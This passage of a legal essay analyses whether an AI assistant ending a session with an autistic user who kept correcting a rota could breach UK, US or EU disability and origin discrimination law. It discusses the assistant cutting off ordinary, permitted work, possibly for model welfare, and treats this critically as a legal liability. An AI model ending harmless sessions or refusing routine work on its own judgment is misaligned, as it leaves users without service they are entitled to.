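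Owen must then show that the company's assistant closed the session because of that style. The company holds the logs, but if he produces enough evidence for a court to infer discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the company. Rerunning the conversation with softer wording could provide some of that evidence. If the assistant left because the exchange seemed unproductive, Owen could argue that his persistence also arose from autism.

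The weakest part of this claim is whether the company knew, or should have known, about Owen's disability. A reasonable company wouldn't infer from eleven corrections that he is autistic, and it shouldn't have to guess. His claim would be stronger if he had mentioned autism in an earlier chat and the assistant had stored it in its memory. The company's software would then have held the information even though no employee had read it. No court appears to have decided whether that counts as knowledge. If Owen explains his autism in a complaint and the assistant later closes another session, the company will find it much harder to say it didn't know.

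A claim of indirect discrimination avoids that difficulty, but it requires evidence that the practice disadvantages autistic people as a group, and that evidence is so far missing. The company could also deny that there is a practice if the assistant had reacted this way only once.

Owen's best claim is probably the one about reasonable adjustments. The company could have foreseen that some autistic users would miss a hint about respect, and a plain warning would have taken almost no effort. The company would reply that he could start a new session at once, so the disadvantage wasn't substantial. It could also cite the Lowell decision, in which the ombudsman thought a business couldn't anticipate specific needs it hadn't heard about. But a clear warning would help many people who read literally, so it isn't a specialised adjustment for Owen.

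If the company had to justify ending the conversation, it would have to name its aim. The EHRC lists preventing abuse or inappropriate use of a service as a legitimate aim, but repeatedly correcting a rota is neither. Model welfare is untested as an aim, and a court might doubt that something so uncertain is a "real, objective consideration". Even if the court accepted it, the company would still have to explain why it didn't first try a gentler measure, such as a plain warning.

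If Owen had called the assistant an idiot in every message after three clear warnings, the company would rely on the Monzo decision, though there were no human staff to protect. If the company had suspended his account after he disclosed his autism, his loss would be greater and it would need a stronger justification. As the case stands, he might win an apology or a change of practice, but he is unlikely to get much money for one lost session.

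A claim against an American provider would also depend on whether the Act applies. The EHRC explains that British courts presume an Act has no effect outside the UK unless Parliament intended otherwise, and that special territorial rules cover online services.

### The United States

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable modifications to their policies when a disabled customer needs them, unless the change would fundamentally alter the service. In *PGA Tour v. Martin* (2001), for example, the Supreme Court required a golf tour to let a player with a circulatory disorder use a cart. Owen could ask for a plain warning before any session ends. A private claimant under this part of the Act can get a court order but not damages.

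American courts disagree about whether this duty covers a business that exists only online. The Act lists types of business, such as restaurants and theatres, that mostly have physical premises. In 1994 the federal appeals court for the First Circuit, which includes Massachusetts, held that the duty isn't limited to physical places. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, requires a connection to a physical place. It allowed a blind customer's claim over the website of Domino's, which has restaurants, but rejected a deaf customer's claim against Netflix, whose service had no such connection. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in California, so a claim against either company there could fail on this point before the court considered the user's tone.

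In *Humphrey v. Memorial Hospitals Association* (2001), an employment case, the Ninth Circuit treated conduct resulting from a disability as generally part of the disability. This is more favourable to disabled people than the approach of other American courts, which more readily allow employers to punish such conduct.

The Supreme Court considered unintended harm in *Alexander v. Choate* (1985). Tennessee had cut the number of hospital days its Medicaid programme would pay for from 20 a year to 14. About 27% of disabled hospital patients on the programme needed more than 14 days, compared with 8% of other patients. The Court recognised that discrimination against disabled people often comes from thoughtlessness, and assumed that the law on federally funded programmes covers some unintended harm. But it upheld the limit because disabled patients still had "meaningful access" to the same benefit.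 A company could make the same argument about a user who can immediately open another chat, though the argument would be much weaker if the user's account had been suspended.

Federal policy has since turned against disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to avoid this kind of liability wherever the law allows and to give its enforcement low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact rules from its regulations on race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, so people can still sue where a statute permits it. The duty to make reasonable modifications doesn't depend on proving disparate impact. The order mainly makes federal agencies less likely to take up a case like Owen's.

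### The European Union

EU law prohibits disability discrimination at work but has no general ban on it in services. Owen would have to rely on national law, such as Germany's equal treatment act, which covers disability in standard consumer contracts.

The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025, requires certain services, including online sales to consumers, to be accessible to disabled people. It probably covers the pages where someone buys a chatbot subscription, but it is less clear whether it covers the conversations themselves. The Act requires information to be understandable, which supports giving users plain warnings, but it has no rule on when a service may cut off a rude customer.

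The EU's AI Act doesn't fill this gap. It requires companies to make sure people are told, in an accessible form, that they are dealing with an AI system. It also bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools, but it defines emotion recognition as using biometric data, such as a face or voice. That definition excludes software that judges hostility only from the meaning of typed words.

### Claims based on language

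Britain's Equality Act protects race, which includes nationality and ethnic or national origins (*Equality Act 2010 handbook for advisers*, 2020), but language is not itself a protected characteristic. A language learner would therefore have to argue that a rule against curt messages puts people of a particular origin at a disadvantage. Sections 15 and 20 cover only disability, so a learner has no right to reasonable adjustments.

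In other ways a learner's case may be simpler. The EHRC explains that under section 19 a claimant must show that the rule causes the disadvantage, but not why. A Greek Cypriot student wouldn't have to prove whether a direct style came from Greek or from texting, but would still need evidence that assistants end harmless chats more often with Greek Cypriot users than with others.

In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by national origin in places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, so it is hard to apply to a chatbot. Its separate rule for federally funded programmes covers more kinds of service, but since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) private claimants can use it only against intentional discrimination. EU law prohibits discrimination in services based on racial or ethnic origin. However, the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2017 case about a car loan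 that a person's country of birth alone doesn't establish their ethnic origin, so a language learner would need to show more than that they were born where people speak another language.
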